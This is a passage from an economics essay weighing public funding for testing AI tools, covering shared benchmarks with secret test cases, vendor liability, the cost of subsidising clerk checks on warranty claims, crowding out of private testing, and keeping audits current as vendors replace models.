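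Wu's argument is strongest for benchmarks and registries. If one office discovers that a tool misreads a treatment code, thousands of others can use that information without reducing its value to the first. A record of what the tool did in one office mostly helps that office and its customers, so there is less reason for taxpayers to fund it. A public benchmark needs some secret test cases, because otherwise vendors could train their tools to pass it without improving them.

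Wu also wants companies to be liable for unchecked output, which would solve a problem that subsidies can't. A free test may show that a tool gets 2% of warranty claims wrong, but a company that bears only a quarter of the loss still won't pay a clerk $0.25 to check each claim.

Paying for the clerk as well could make matters worse. The thin-margin warranty company that bore the full cost of errors lost 11 cents a case even with the clerk's check, so it was right to stop using the tool. If the government paid for the check, the company would earn 14 cents a case and keep using the tool. Taxpayers would spend 25 cents a case to preserve a use of AI that costs society 11 cents a case more than it is worth. The cost of subsidizing a shared test doesn't grow with the number of cases, and some companies may stop using the tool after seeing the results.

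Public money may also replace private spending. If half of a tool's buyers would have tested it anyway, half of a grant that funds a separate test for each buyer adds no new testing. Funding a single published test wastes less because many buyers can use it instead of running their own.

Speed is a harder problem, because vendors such as OpenAI now replace their models within months. An audit that took eight months, as Stanford's did, would describe a model that many customers had already stopped using. A public tester would need to keep its test cases and rerun them whenever a vendor changed the model, which requires money every year rather than a single grant. The tester would also need the vendor to announce each change before customers started relying on the new version.
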